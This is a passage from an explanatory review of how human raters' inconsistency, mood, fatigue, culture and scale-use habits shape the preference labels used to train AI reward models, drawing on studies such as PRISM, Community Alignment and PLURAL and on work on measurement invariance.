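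These figures are rough because they come from ten people, but they suggest that many slight preferences barely last a few days. The researchers dropped the slight preferences from their training and test data, much as Bai and colleagues had dropped the weakest comparisons at Anthropic.

People are more consistent on some other tasks. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used a five-point scale to judge how alike two AI responses were. When they saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, every rating was within one point of the original. Judging similarity probably depends less on personal standards than choosing a favourite does.

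People may also fail to notice when their answer has been switched. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants didn't report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials. One person chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which contained a factual error, for its "specific and accurate information".

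Psychologists call this choice blindness. It shows that people can invent reasons for a choice afterwards, which is a problem for developers who use written explanations to check labels. It is weaker evidence that people had no real reason for their original choices. They saw only one response when they explained their choice, so they may have forgotten which one they had chosen, and some who noticed may not have wanted to object. Wu found some sign of awareness in 40% of participants. Someone can also have a good reason for choosing a reply and forget it a minute later.

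### Mood as information

A person's mood could change between two judgements. In 1983, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people use their current feelings as information about whatever they are judging. In one of their experiments, people surveyed by telephone on sunny days reported being more satisfied with their lives than those surveyed on rainy days. The difference disappeared when the interviewer mentioned the weather beforehand, apparently because people then realized where their mood came from and discounted it.

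This differs from the affect heuristic, in which the feeling comes from the thing being judged, as when a reply offering condolences comforts the rater. A rater who is gloomy because of the rain may mistake that gloom for a reaction to the reply and judge the reply cold. If the theory is right, reminding raters of the weather or their long shift could reduce the error.

The weather result is doubtful. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless reported in 2013 that weather had almost no relationship with life satisfaction among more than a million Americans. This is a reason not to assume that a rater's passing mood has a large effect, though it doesn't rule out mood effects in general, since weather may hardly change people's moods.

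### Fatigue

Fatigue may make a rater choose more randomly, which makes the labels less informative without favouring either reply. It may also change what the rater prefers, for instance by making short replies more attractive. If many tired raters shared that preference, the reward model would learn it.

Most of the evidence concerns errors in tasks with known answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people who sorted images into ten categories. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, but one person was almost perfect for about 120 images and then became much worse. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers chose these people because their accuracy changed, so they aren't typical.

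*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. At first, they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row on average. By the sixth and seventh batches, this had risen to between 1.7 and 1.9, although the trend was weak for one of the three. Agreement between them had also fallen. This would fit people labelling with less thought, but the later batches might also have contained more texts of the same kind.

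Judgements of taste don't always drift in this way. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether passages from research papers were annoying. Of 80 hidden repeats, one person gave 61 the same label as before and the other gave 67 the same label. Neither found passages steadily more annoying as a batch went on. However, one of them found 5.6% of passages from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. Mood or a stricter standard could have caused the increase.

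*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) describes a system that chooses raters according to their mood and tiredness. The system reduced labelling errors, but the raters were simulated, and the simulation assumed that fatigue would make them less accurate. The study shows how a developer could use information about mood and tiredness, but it provides no evidence about how mood affects real people.

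### The rater-state hypothesis

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stressful working conditions may affect many raters in the same direction. The paper defines a *rater state shift* as a sustained, systematic change in a rater's condition, such as growing distress. The shift becomes a *rater state confound* when the label reflects that condition instead of a stable judgement of the replies. If many raters share the confound because they work under similar conditions, the result is *correlated rater state bias*.

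They add the rater's state, s, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B in state s) = σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

Here r(A, s) is how good response A seems to a rater in state s. Unlike the ordinary formula, this one allows the same response to seem better to a distressed rater than to a calm one. A developer who doesn't know the raters' states sees only the average over those states.

Suppose that calm raters are indifferent between the warm and the plain reply to the bereaved user, so they choose the warm one with probability 0.50. Strained raters choose it with probability 0.73, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. If 40% of the labels come from strained raters, the overall probability is:

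0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.73 ≈ 0.59

The reward model will therefore learn a score gap of about 0.37 in favour of warmth, which matches neither the calm raters nor the strained ones. Collecting more labels would make the developer more certain of the 59% share without bringing it closer to the calm raters' 50%. The measured share would usually fall between 56% and 62% with 1,000 independent labels, and between about 58.9% and 59.5% with 100,000. Testing the reward model on further labels from the same workforce wouldn't reveal the problem, because those labels would contain the same mixture.

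Training could then enlarge the difference. In an idealized calculation, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that a score gap multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. With a gap of 0.37, the odds of the warm reply rise by a factor of about 1.4 if λ is 1, but by about 40 if λ is 0.1. Real training may not reach this result.

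The bias can arise whenever strain is common and usually pushes choices the same way, even if raters don't influence one another. If some strained raters wanted more warmth and others less, the effects could cancel out. Separately, correlation between raters means that a large workforce provides less information than it seems to. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and together provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

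All these numbers are invented for illustration. Nobody has measured what share of preference labels comes from strained raters or how much strain changes their choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk base their concern mainly on reports about content moderators, who have reviewed large volumes of disturbing material with little support. Some of those workers may also compare AI responses, and some prompts in preference work are about abuse or suicide. But the paper offers no direct evidence that moderation work or disturbing prompts have changed a preference label.

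### Predictions and a proposed audit

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters will favour replies that validate the user's feelings immediately and unconditionally and are slower to suggest practical help. Their most direct prediction is that this preference grows as a rater sees more distressing content. Only companies with records of individual raters can test this prediction.

The other four predictions concern the resulting models:

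- A model should show this style mostly when users describe trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all when they ask neutral questions.
- Models trained by different workforces under different conditions should differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models should contain more validation relative to practical suggestions when a user is distressed.
- When a prompt falls between a safety refusal and emotional support, affected models should lean towards support.

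The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, divided equally between trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Researchers would collect at least five replies to each prompt from every model and classify the sentences. One measure is the ratio of validating sentences to sentences offering practical help, with one added to each count. A reply with five validating sentences and one offering practical help scores 3, while a reply with three of each scores 1.

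The audit could show that a model has the predicted style, but not why. A company may have wanted a comforting chatbot, or its calm raters may have liked comforting replies. The planned pilot study has even less connection to human raters, because it compares three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model, and GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for one of them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that the pilot tests only whether their measures work, and that establishing the cause would require data about raters or a controlled experiment.

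No published experiment seems to have induced or recorded people's moods and then measured how mood affected their choices between AI responses, so the idea that mood biases preference labels remains a hypothesis. Testing it looks feasible. *Manipulating emotions for ground truth emotion analysis* (2020) recruited 525 people online and randomly assigned them to watch film clips intended to make them happy, sad or neither. Those participants then wrote about their feelings, but a similar group could compare warm and plain AI replies instead.

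## What do people from different cultures prefer in AI responses?

Culture is a trait that can influence a rater's choices for decades, while a mood may pass by the next morning. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe culture as the meanings, practices and products that people share, and note that it can differ by class, age or profession as well as geography. Culture may affect which values a rater wants a reply to respect, how directly they expect others to speak, and which emotions they like to feel or see expressed.

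Even fairly similar countries differ in how people console the bereaved. In a comparison of sympathy cards described in *Cultural Scripts of Traumatic Stress*, German cards were more likely than American ones to acknowledge grief and show images of death, and less likely to offer positive messages. According to *Compassion in Mexico and the United States*, Americans generally prefer to send uplifting cards and consider them more compassionate, while Germans prefer to send cards that focus on grief. If people judge chatbots in the same way, many American raters might like a reply telling a bereaved user that their father lives on in their memories, while many German raters might find it evasive.

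### The feelings people want to have

In *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, Tsai, Knutson and Fung (2006) proposed that the feelings people want to have (ideal affect) differ from the feelings they do have (actual affect). According to their theory, culture influences ideal affect more than actual affect, while temperament has more influence on actual affect. The theory also holds that people do things that bring their feelings closer to their ideal.

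To measure this, researchers ask people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they feel emotions such as excitement, calm and sadness in a typical week, and then how much they would ideally like to feel them. The theory separates how pleasant a feeling is from how much arousal it involves. Excitement and calm are both pleasant, but excitement is high in arousal and calm is low.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pooled 124 datasets with over 31,000 participants. Cultural groups differed more in how they wanted to feel (ideal affect) than in how they actually felt. European Americans valued excitement and similar states more than East Asians and East Asian Americans did. Tsai developed affect valuation theory, and many of the co-authors had collected the data, but the main findings held across research teams and in unpublished work.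 But East Asian groups also differed from one another, European Americans came to value calm more over the two decades studied, and ideal affect varied with age, gender and social class.

One explanation is that people want the feelings that help them get along with others in the way their society expects. Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) concluded from a survey and three experiments that people who want to influence others value excitement more, while people who want to adjust to others value calm more. But not all societies that prize close relationships prefer calm. *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?* reports that people in Latin America tend to value excitement over calm, because lively expression helps build relationships there.

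*Ideal affect in daily life* (Tsai, 2017) reports that ideal affect also influences how people judge others and which products they choose. European American raters might therefore like an excited chatbot more than East Asian raters do. The very positive answers in LMArena's data could then have pleased some groups and annoyed others, and a single coefficient would hide that difference. This is only a prediction, because the theory's questions are about how people want to feel, and someone who wants to feel calm may still enjoy a cheerful assistant.

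The emotions people show can also differ from the ones they want to feel. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier study in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated how strongly they would express various emotions in everyday situations. Latin Americans expressed more emotion overall. They favoured emotions that connect people, such as friendliness and guilt, over emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger. European Americans showed the reverse pattern. When six language models answered the same questions as members of each group, all six favoured the connecting emotions for both groups, so they misrepresented even European Americans.

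### Warmth and directness in AI

*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) reports a more direct test of preferences for emotional expression, using an AI voice whose designers had set its emotions from ratings in the United States. The researchers adjusted the voice to average ratings from Chinese, Indonesian or Japanese participants, then played the original and adapted versions to other people from the same group without saying which was which. Chinese listeners preferred their adapted version 64.8% of the time, Indonesians 69.8% and Japanese 65.6%. All three groups also preferred their own version to those adapted for the other two.

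This is evidence that culture affects which emotional expression people prefer, at least in speech. Written replies lack the pitch and pace that convey emotion in a voice, so the percentages may not apply to chatbots. People within each group also differed. When the researchers adjusted the voice to one person's ratings, that person preferred it 76% of the time. Different people took part in the two tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a group average doesn't fully reflect its members' preferences.

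Ge and colleagues asked 348 people to imagine an ideal AI, such as one that manages a home or monitors endangered animals. Respondents chose between paired descriptions, such as an AI with feelings and emotions and one without. Among Chinese respondents, 82% chose the AI with feelings, compared with 44% of African Americans and 24% of European Americans. For an AI that maintains a personal connection with people, the figures were 66%, 36% and 21%. The Chinese respondents were mostly men and averaged about nine years younger than the European Americans, but these differences alone seem unlikely to explain such large gaps.

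These are preferences people stated about imaginary systems. Someone who likes the idea of an AI with feelings might still pick the plain reply to the bereaved user because it is quicker to read. The Chinese results also may not apply to all of East Asia. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) cites an early study in which Americans liked robots more as they looked more human, while Japanese participants liked them less, although later research found a different pattern.

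The same paper applies the anthropologist Edward Hall's distinction between high-context cultures, where people leave much of their meaning implicit, and low-context cultures, where they state it openly. A direct chatbot might tell the bereaved user, "Don't use your father's account." An indirect one might say it could be worth speaking to the bank first. A rater from a high-context culture may find the first reply rude, and a rater from a low-context culture may not realise that the second is a warning. They would then disagree about how clear the advice is as well as how polite. Hall's theory makes this plausible, but it is a broad generalisation about societies and can't predict a particular rater's choice.

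### From PRISM to a five-country survey

Researchers have studied values more extensively than warmth or directness. Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset was an early attempt to collect people's preferences between AI responses across many countries, but *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) notes that over 40% of the participants came from the United States and Britain and over 65% were white. Only about 1% of the comparisons were in languages other than English. PRISM showed that preferences vary with the person and the context. It is harder to say how much of that variation comes from culture, because participants wrote their own prompts and only one person judged the responses to each prompt. If Brazilians and Britons chose different kinds of responses, they might have had different tastes or asked different questions.

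*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) avoided this problem by showing people the same prompts. It surveyed 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the country's population on characteristics such as age, gender, education and region. The 60 prompts were everyday requests, such as help with a headline or with talking to one's mother. Each participant saw 20 of them, usually in the country's main language, and chose the best of four short replies to each.

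Most of the prompts tested one of two value dimensions, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

- Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties, authority and national pride, while secular-rational values give more weight to reason and individual autonomy.
- Survival values emphasise economic and physical security, while self-expression values emphasise tolerance, equality and a say in decisions.

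Each of these prompts had four replies. Two leaned towards opposite ends of a dimension, one was balanced, and one was the ordinary reply of Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta. The researchers scored a choice of the secular-rational or self-expression reply as 1, the balanced reply as 0.5 and the opposite reply as 0, then averaged each person's scores.

The averages varied widely within every country, but their distributions looked similar across countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues concluded that the two dimensions didn't explain differences between countries on these prompts. They suggest that the prompts were too ordinary and unpolitical. Inglehart and Welzel had asked about God, abortion and national pride, while one of these prompts requested a headline about a holiday in Miami.

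The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to judge which values the answers expressed. In English, almost all the models favoured secular-rational and self-expression values. They estimate that these answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

That estimate probably exaggerates the mismatch, because each person's average came from few choices. About 14 of the 20 prompts each person saw tested one of the two dimensions, perhaps seven for each. The main analysis also excluded every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama reply, which Americans did 61% of the time. That would leave a typical American with about three scored choices per dimension. With so few choices, someone picking at random among the three scored replies would get an average below 0.2 or above 0.8 about 30% of the time. Some people the models seemed not to match may simply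 have chosen inconsistently.

The excluded choices also suggest a difference between countries. People chose the ordinary reply 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Its style or values may suit Americans best. But all the replies were written in English and then translated, which may also have made the ordinary reply less appealing.

### How similar replies hide differences

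Zhang, Milli and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, researchers can't detect this difference from the replies people choose.

An extra term in the Bradley–Terry formula makes the point precisely:

P(rater i prefers A to B) = σ(q_A − q_B + w_i(f_A − f_B))

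Here q is the general quality of a reply, f is how religious it is, and w_i is how much rater i values religious content. Suppose a religious reply with f = 1 and a secular reply with f = 0 have the same q. A rater with w_i = 2 will choose the religious reply 88% of the time, and a rater with w_i = −2 will choose it 12% of the time. If both replies are secular and equally good, f_A − f_B is zero, so w_i has no effect and every rater chooses each reply half the time. Adding raters from more countries wouldn't help estimate w_i, because their choices between those two replies don't depend on it.

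Developers usually get several replies by asking a model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words. The model generates each reply independently, so the replies often express the same values. If 4% of a model's replies were traditional, only about 15% of sets of four would include one (1 − 0.96⁴). In the tests, 15% of sets of four included a traditional reply and 30% included a survival-oriented one, averaged across models.

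As a remedy, Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked a model to write all four replies at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented reply to 53%.

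They then tested whether models could learn more from the varied replies. GPT-4o simulated a rater who always favoured one set of values, and chose among replies to PRISM's prompts. The researchers trained Llama models on those choices and measured how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers closer to the chosen values than the original model's. For traditional values, the larger Llama model trained by direct preference optimization won 50% of these comparisons after learning from ordinary samples, 53% with PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 models, and 82% with negatively correlated sampling.

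Most win rates rose considerably with the varied replies, but when the researchers only showed the smaller Llama model ten examples of survival-oriented choices, its win rate was 43% with those replies and 49% with PRISM's. The experiment shows that a dataset can fail to record a preference even when the rater holds it consistently. It can't show what people in any country prefer, because GPT-4o supplied the choices.

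Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters from the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so researchers can compare raters from different backgrounds. The team told raters to follow only their own opinion, and raters explained 44% of their choices in writing. The typical rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM.

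The raters are less representative than the survey participants. They all needed some English to follow the instructions. In India, 69% were men and about 82% had completed a degree or other post-secondary course. The dataset includes smaller groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education. The ratings may therefore not reflect how people with little schooling or no English want a chatbot to speak to them.

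### What counts as acceptable in Malaysia

Choosing a favourite can also hide that a rater would accept several replies. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot asked when Malaysia became independent. It could answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A rater from Sabah might object to an answer that gives only 1957.

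Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians from a range of ethnic groups to judge replies to prompts based on local online discussions. For each of 107 prompts, three people marked each of three replies as acceptable or not. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two replies were each acceptable to a majority of the judges. The researchers argue that picking a single best reply discards answers that are valid from different cultural, historical or regional viewpoints.

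The 79% figure doesn't show that such viewpoints caused the pattern. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had accepted each one independently at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two replies with majority support. The study also assigned prompts without regard to ethnicity, so its results don't show whether Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous participants accepted different replies. They do show that people often find more than one answer acceptable, which a preference label can't record.

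### What people consider typical of their country

Agarwal and colleagues asked people which values were common in their country. Their dataset, PLURAL, is based on the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries. Language models turned the survey answers of 100 respondents in each of 20 countries into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted the respondent's stated values and one that didn't. This produced about 500,000 artificial preference labels, which the researchers used to train separate versions of a small Llama model for individual countries.

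In a blind evaluation, 176 people from India, Brazil and Japan compared replies from these models with replies from others. The question was which reply was "more typical of values commonly held in" their country:

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original Llama model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| A model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | Not tested | 57% |

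The table shows how often evaluators chose the PLURAL model. The two results for Brazil and the overall result against Community Alignment were not statistically significant. The researchers selected the 36 prompts on which an automatic measure showed the largest differences between the two models, so PLURAL's advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

A person can consider a reply typical of their country and still dislike it. For example, a young Indian woman might see advice to obey her parents as typically Indian but prefer a different reply. Agarwal and colleagues asked evaluators what was typical of their country because the evaluators, who were mostly young and male, didn't represent their countries. But people may answer this question from stereotypes, so a model that does well on it may be good at reproducing those stereotypes.

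The original survey answers differed clearly between countries. A statistical model given only a person's answers could identify which of five countries they came from with 89% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance. This is consistent with the similar distributions that Zhang, Milli and colleagues found, because people can hold different views about religion and authority but want much the same help with a headline.

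### Country, language and religion

Most of these studies used country or ethnicity to represent culture:

| Study | What people judged | What it measured | Stand-in for culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | Feelings they have and would like to have | Stated values | Country and ethnicity |
| Ge and colleagues | Descriptions of an ideal AI | Stated wishes | Country and ethnicity |
| *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* | Versions of an AI voice | Preferences between responses | Chinese, Indonesian or Japanese background |
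| Kirk and colleagues (PRISM) | Replies to their own prompts | Preferences between responses | Country and personal background |
| Zhang, Milli and colleagues | Replies to shared prompts | Preferences between responses | Country, usually with its main language |
| Chua and colleagues | Each reply separately | Acceptability | Country, with several ethnic groups |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Which reply was more typical | Representativeness | Country |

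A rater's country is easy to record, but people from the same country can disagree sharply. In a 2024 survey of young Malaysians cited by Chua and colleagues, 49% supported special privileges for Malays and indigenous peoples, and 48% supported equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of those in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. Recording only that a rater is Malaysian would hide this division. The survey does not measure how much of the variation between individual raters such groups explain.

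Language is also a poor substitute for culture. In the five-country survey, half of the Indian participants chose to read the replies in Hindi and half in English, and their choice may have reflected differences in education or region. Experiments also show that prompting a language model in a different language doesn't always produce the responses expected from the associated culture. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that all six of their models matched Latin Americans' emotional expression better when prompted in English than in Spanish. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), models gave higher ratings to both excitement and calm as ideal feelings when prompted in English than in Chinese, although the researchers had used ideal affect theory to predict higher ratings for calm in Chinese.

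Using one language for everyone causes a different problem, since it can hide preferences specific to other languages. Agarwal and colleagues generated all of PLURAL in English so that language differences wouldn't obscure differences in values. But French speakers must choose between the familiar *tu* and the formal *vous*, and English has no equivalent. An English dataset can't show whether a grieving French user would find *tu* comforting or disrespectful.

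People can share preferences with members of their religion abroad that they don't share with their neighbours. An observant Catholic in Brazil may want much the same religious condolences as one in Italy, while a secular person in either country might find them intrusive. Giving every Brazilian the reply most Brazilians prefer would ignore that difference. Asking users about their religion would probably help a developer predict whether they'd welcome a mention of faith more than knowing their country would, and asking whether they want one would be better still.

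## Does the same rating mean the same thing in different cultures?

If raters in Italy give a chatbot's reply an average of 4 out of 5 and raters in Japan give it 3, the Italians may like the reply more. But the two groups could also have the same opinion and use the points on the scale differently, compare the reply with different standards, or understand the question differently.

### Response styles

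A response style is a habit of using a rating scale in a certain way, whatever the question. People with an extreme response style choose the ends of the scale more often than others who hold the same opinions. People with an acquiescent style tend to agree with any statement, so they may agree both that a reply is warm and that it is cold.

A simple formula shows how such habits affect a rating:

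rating = intercept + loading × opinion + error

The opinion is what the rater really thinks of the reply, which researchers can't observe directly. The intercept is the rating a person with a neutral opinion gives. The loading is how many points the rating rises when the opinion improves by one unit. The error covers slips and other random influences.

Suppose three groups of raters all think that the warm reply to the bereaved user is good (an opinion of +1) and the plain reply is poor (−1). Without any error, they would give these ratings:

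| Group | Intercept | Loading | Warm reply | Plain reply | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Agreeing | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Extreme | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

A researcher who compared the ratings of the plain reply would wrongly conclude that the agreeing group liked it best, and comparing the gaps would wrongly suggest that the extreme group cared twice as much about warmth.

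### Different standards of comparison

A rating can also depend on what the rater compares things with. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, call this the reference-group effect. They imagine one country where the average man is 5 feet 8 inches tall and another where the average is 6 feet. A man of 5 feet 9 inches may feel tall in the first country, while a man of 5 feet 11 inches may feel short in the second. If both men rated their own height, the shorter man would then give the higher rating.

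Fourteen academic experts on Japan largely agreed that Japanese people were more group-minded and less independent than North Americans. But in 76 published comparisons of how group-minded or independent East Asians and North Americans consider themselves, only 42 results went in the expected direction, which is no better than chance.

Heine and colleagues then questioned 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. The expected difference between the two groups was weak when the questions specified no comparison, but clear when people compared themselves with the other country's population.

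Those answers might have come from stereotypes about the other country, so the researchers also examined earlier questionnaires that hadn't mentioned any comparison. Canadians of Asian descent described themselves as less independent and more group-minded than Canadians of European descent did. Yet Canadians as a whole scored higher than Japanese people on both qualities. Heine and colleagues argue that people within a country share roughly the same standard, so differences between them remain visible. A tendency to agree with questionnaire statements could explain why Canadians scored higher on both qualities, but not why the gap between independence and group-mindedness scores was about the same in both countries.

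*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* disputes the effect with data from two international surveys. People in richer countries rated their own social and economic status higher. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, the effect should have hidden this difference. But Heine and colleagues had accepted that comparison is only one influence on people's answers. People may also have a clearer idea of what "upper class" means internationally than of how independent people are abroad, so the effect probably varies from question to question.

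Raters could apply different standards to chatbots too. Those used to very formal customer service might call a reply casual, while others call it polite. These differences matter less when the same people rate two replies, because they can apply one standard to both.

### Choosing a reply instead of rating it

A choice between two replies depends on the difference between them, so the intercept cancels out:

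(intercept + loading × opinion of A) − (intercept + loading × opinion of B) = loading × (opinion of A − opinion of B)

All three groups in the table would therefore choose the warm reply. The larger loading widens the gap but doesn't change which reply scores higher.

Response styles can return if raters also report how strongly they prefer a reply. Someone who avoids the ends of a scale will choose "slightly better" more often. Dropping the weakest preferences, as Bai and colleagues did, would therefore discard more labels from a group with this habit, even if its members felt as strongly as everyone else.

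Asking raters to choose between replies also doesn't help when whole groups understand the question differently, as individual raters do in Ghafouri and colleagues' example of "helpful". Suppose two equally large groups agree that the warm reply is more comforting and that the plain one conveys the information more efficiently. If one group takes "helpful" to mean informative, it will choose the plain reply, and if the other takes it to mean comforting, it will choose the warm one. A reward model trained on both groups' labels would score the replies as equally good, even though the groups agreed about what each reply did better.

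When a rater takes "helpful" to mean comforting, it can be hard to tell whether they have misunderstood the question or hold different values. They may think comfort is what a bereaved person needs most. Asking separately about information and comfort would make the question clearer, but researchers would still have to find out which the rater thinks matters more.

### What researchers can compare

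A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing, on the same scale, in different groups. Researchers usually need several questions about the same opinion to test this, because a high rating on one question could come from a high intercept or a favourable opinion. They might ask how caring, sincere, friendly and understanding a reply seems, and treat the answers as four signs of how warm the rater finds it. They then fit the formula to all the groups and check whether the fit gets much worse when the groups must have the same loadings or intercepts.

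There are three main levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | What must match across groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | The general structure of people's opinions, but not their scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Gaps between replies, and how strongly warmth is related to other opinions |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average opinions of a reply |

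If "helpful" correlates with questions about information in one group and questions about comfort in another, even configural invariance fails. The extreme group in the earlier example has a different loading, which violates metric invariance. The agreeing group has the same loading as the moderate group but a different intercept, so researchers could compare the gaps between replies across those two groups, but not the groups' average ratings.

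These tests can miss a habit that affects every question equally. If one group adds a point to all four answers about warmth, the model's results look the same as if that group really found the reply warmer. Adding a question about how cold the reply seems would help, because raters who find the reply warmer should score lower on it, while raters who agree with everything will score higher.

Sometimes only one question works differently across cultures. Psychologists call this differential item functioning, a term from educational testing. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) explains that a test question has this problem if equally able people have unequal chances of answering it correctly. With ratings, the problem arises when people in different groups hold the same opinion but tend to answer the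 question differently. Suppose Italian and Japanese raters give a reply similar scores for caring, friendliness and understanding, but the Japanese raters give it much lower scores for sincerity. The Japanese word for "sincere" may set a higher standard than the Italian one.

Translation can affect even maths problems. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that an average of 48.3% of the items in MGSM, a set of translated school maths problems, showed significant differential item functioning relative to English. Language models answered these problems, so the figure isn't an estimate for human raters.

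Researchers often look for a faulty question by comparing it with the others. King and colleagues point out that this becomes inconsistent when every question is tested this way, because each one is suspected of being faulty and then used as part of the standard for judging the rest. Researchers can also check whether a rater is unusually harsh towards particular groups or under particular conditions. *Rating the Raters* (2026) calls this differential rater functioning.

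### Ratings of AI-generated music

In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026) tried to separate differences in how people use a rating scale from differences in what they perceive. They had 361 people in Argentina, Italy and Japan listen to short clips that a music model had generated from prompts for sweet, sour, bitter or salty music. Each person gave 36 ratings from 1 to 5, covering four tastes, six emotions, and heat and cold.

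The researchers measured agreeing style by each person's average rating and extreme style by the share of ratings that were 1 or 5. They also reported how much each person's ratings varied:

| Measure | Japan | Argentina | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement index (average rating) | 2.69 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| Extremity index (share of 1s and 5s) | 26% | 48% | 47% |
| Standard deviation of a person's ratings | 1.17 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

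Japanese participants gave higher ratings to both pleasant and unpleasant emotions, which suggests a response style more than a greater liking for the music. The extremity index is harder to interpret. The Argentine and Italian ratings averaged near 2, so at most about 12% of them could have been 5s, and most of their "extreme" ratings were 1s. Those participants may have thought many of the words didn't fit the clips. The Japanese ratings also varied more, which is unlikely if those participants were just keeping to the middle of the scale.

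Spanio and colleagues then standardised each person's ratings by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. Before this step, the overall difference between countries had a partial eta squared of 0.069, meaning it accounted for 6.9% of the variation left after setting aside the other factors. Afterwards, the figure was almost zero.

Countries still differed after standardising in which words they rated highly overall (2.6% before and 2.8% after) and in which words they associated with each kind of clip (1.6% and 1.8%). Rougher-sounding clips tended to seem sour to Italians, bitter to Argentines, and both to Japanese listeners. A general habit of giving high or low ratings couldn't produce this pattern. But the translated words for "sour" and "bitter" might have slightly different meanings, and the Japanese participants were younger and had less musical training.

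The words also formed different groups in each country. In Japan, people who rated a clip as sweet tended to rate it as happy and hot too, while in Italy "sweet" grouped with almost no other word. This suggests that even configural invariance may not hold, but the analysis was exploratory, and Spanio and colleagues acknowledge that a formal invariance test would be stronger evidence.

### How standardising can erase an opinion

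Standardising sets each person's average rating to zero, so the overall difference between countries had to disappear. Spanio and colleagues acknowledge this in their methods but still conclude that much of the apparent difference came from how people used the scale. The difference would also have disappeared if Japanese listeners had really heard more taste and emotion in the clips.

The same problem would arise with chatbot replies. Suppose one rater gives three replies 5, 4 and 3, and another gives them 3, 2 and 1. Standardising turns both sets of ratings into 1, 0 and −1. This is useful if the second rater is merely strict, but if they think all three replies are poor, it erases that opinion. Ratings of 5, 3 and 1 also become 1, 0 and −1, so standardising can also hide how large a difference a rater sees between the replies.

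Standardised ratings can still show that two groups favour different replies, but not that a chatbot serves one group worse in general. Worse service would lower all of that group's ratings, and standardising removes that difference.

### Anchoring vignettes

To compare overall levels, researchers need a reference point that is the same for everyone. King and colleagues proposed anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves.

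A 2002 survey to test the method asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexicans, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in an election widely regarded as free and fair.

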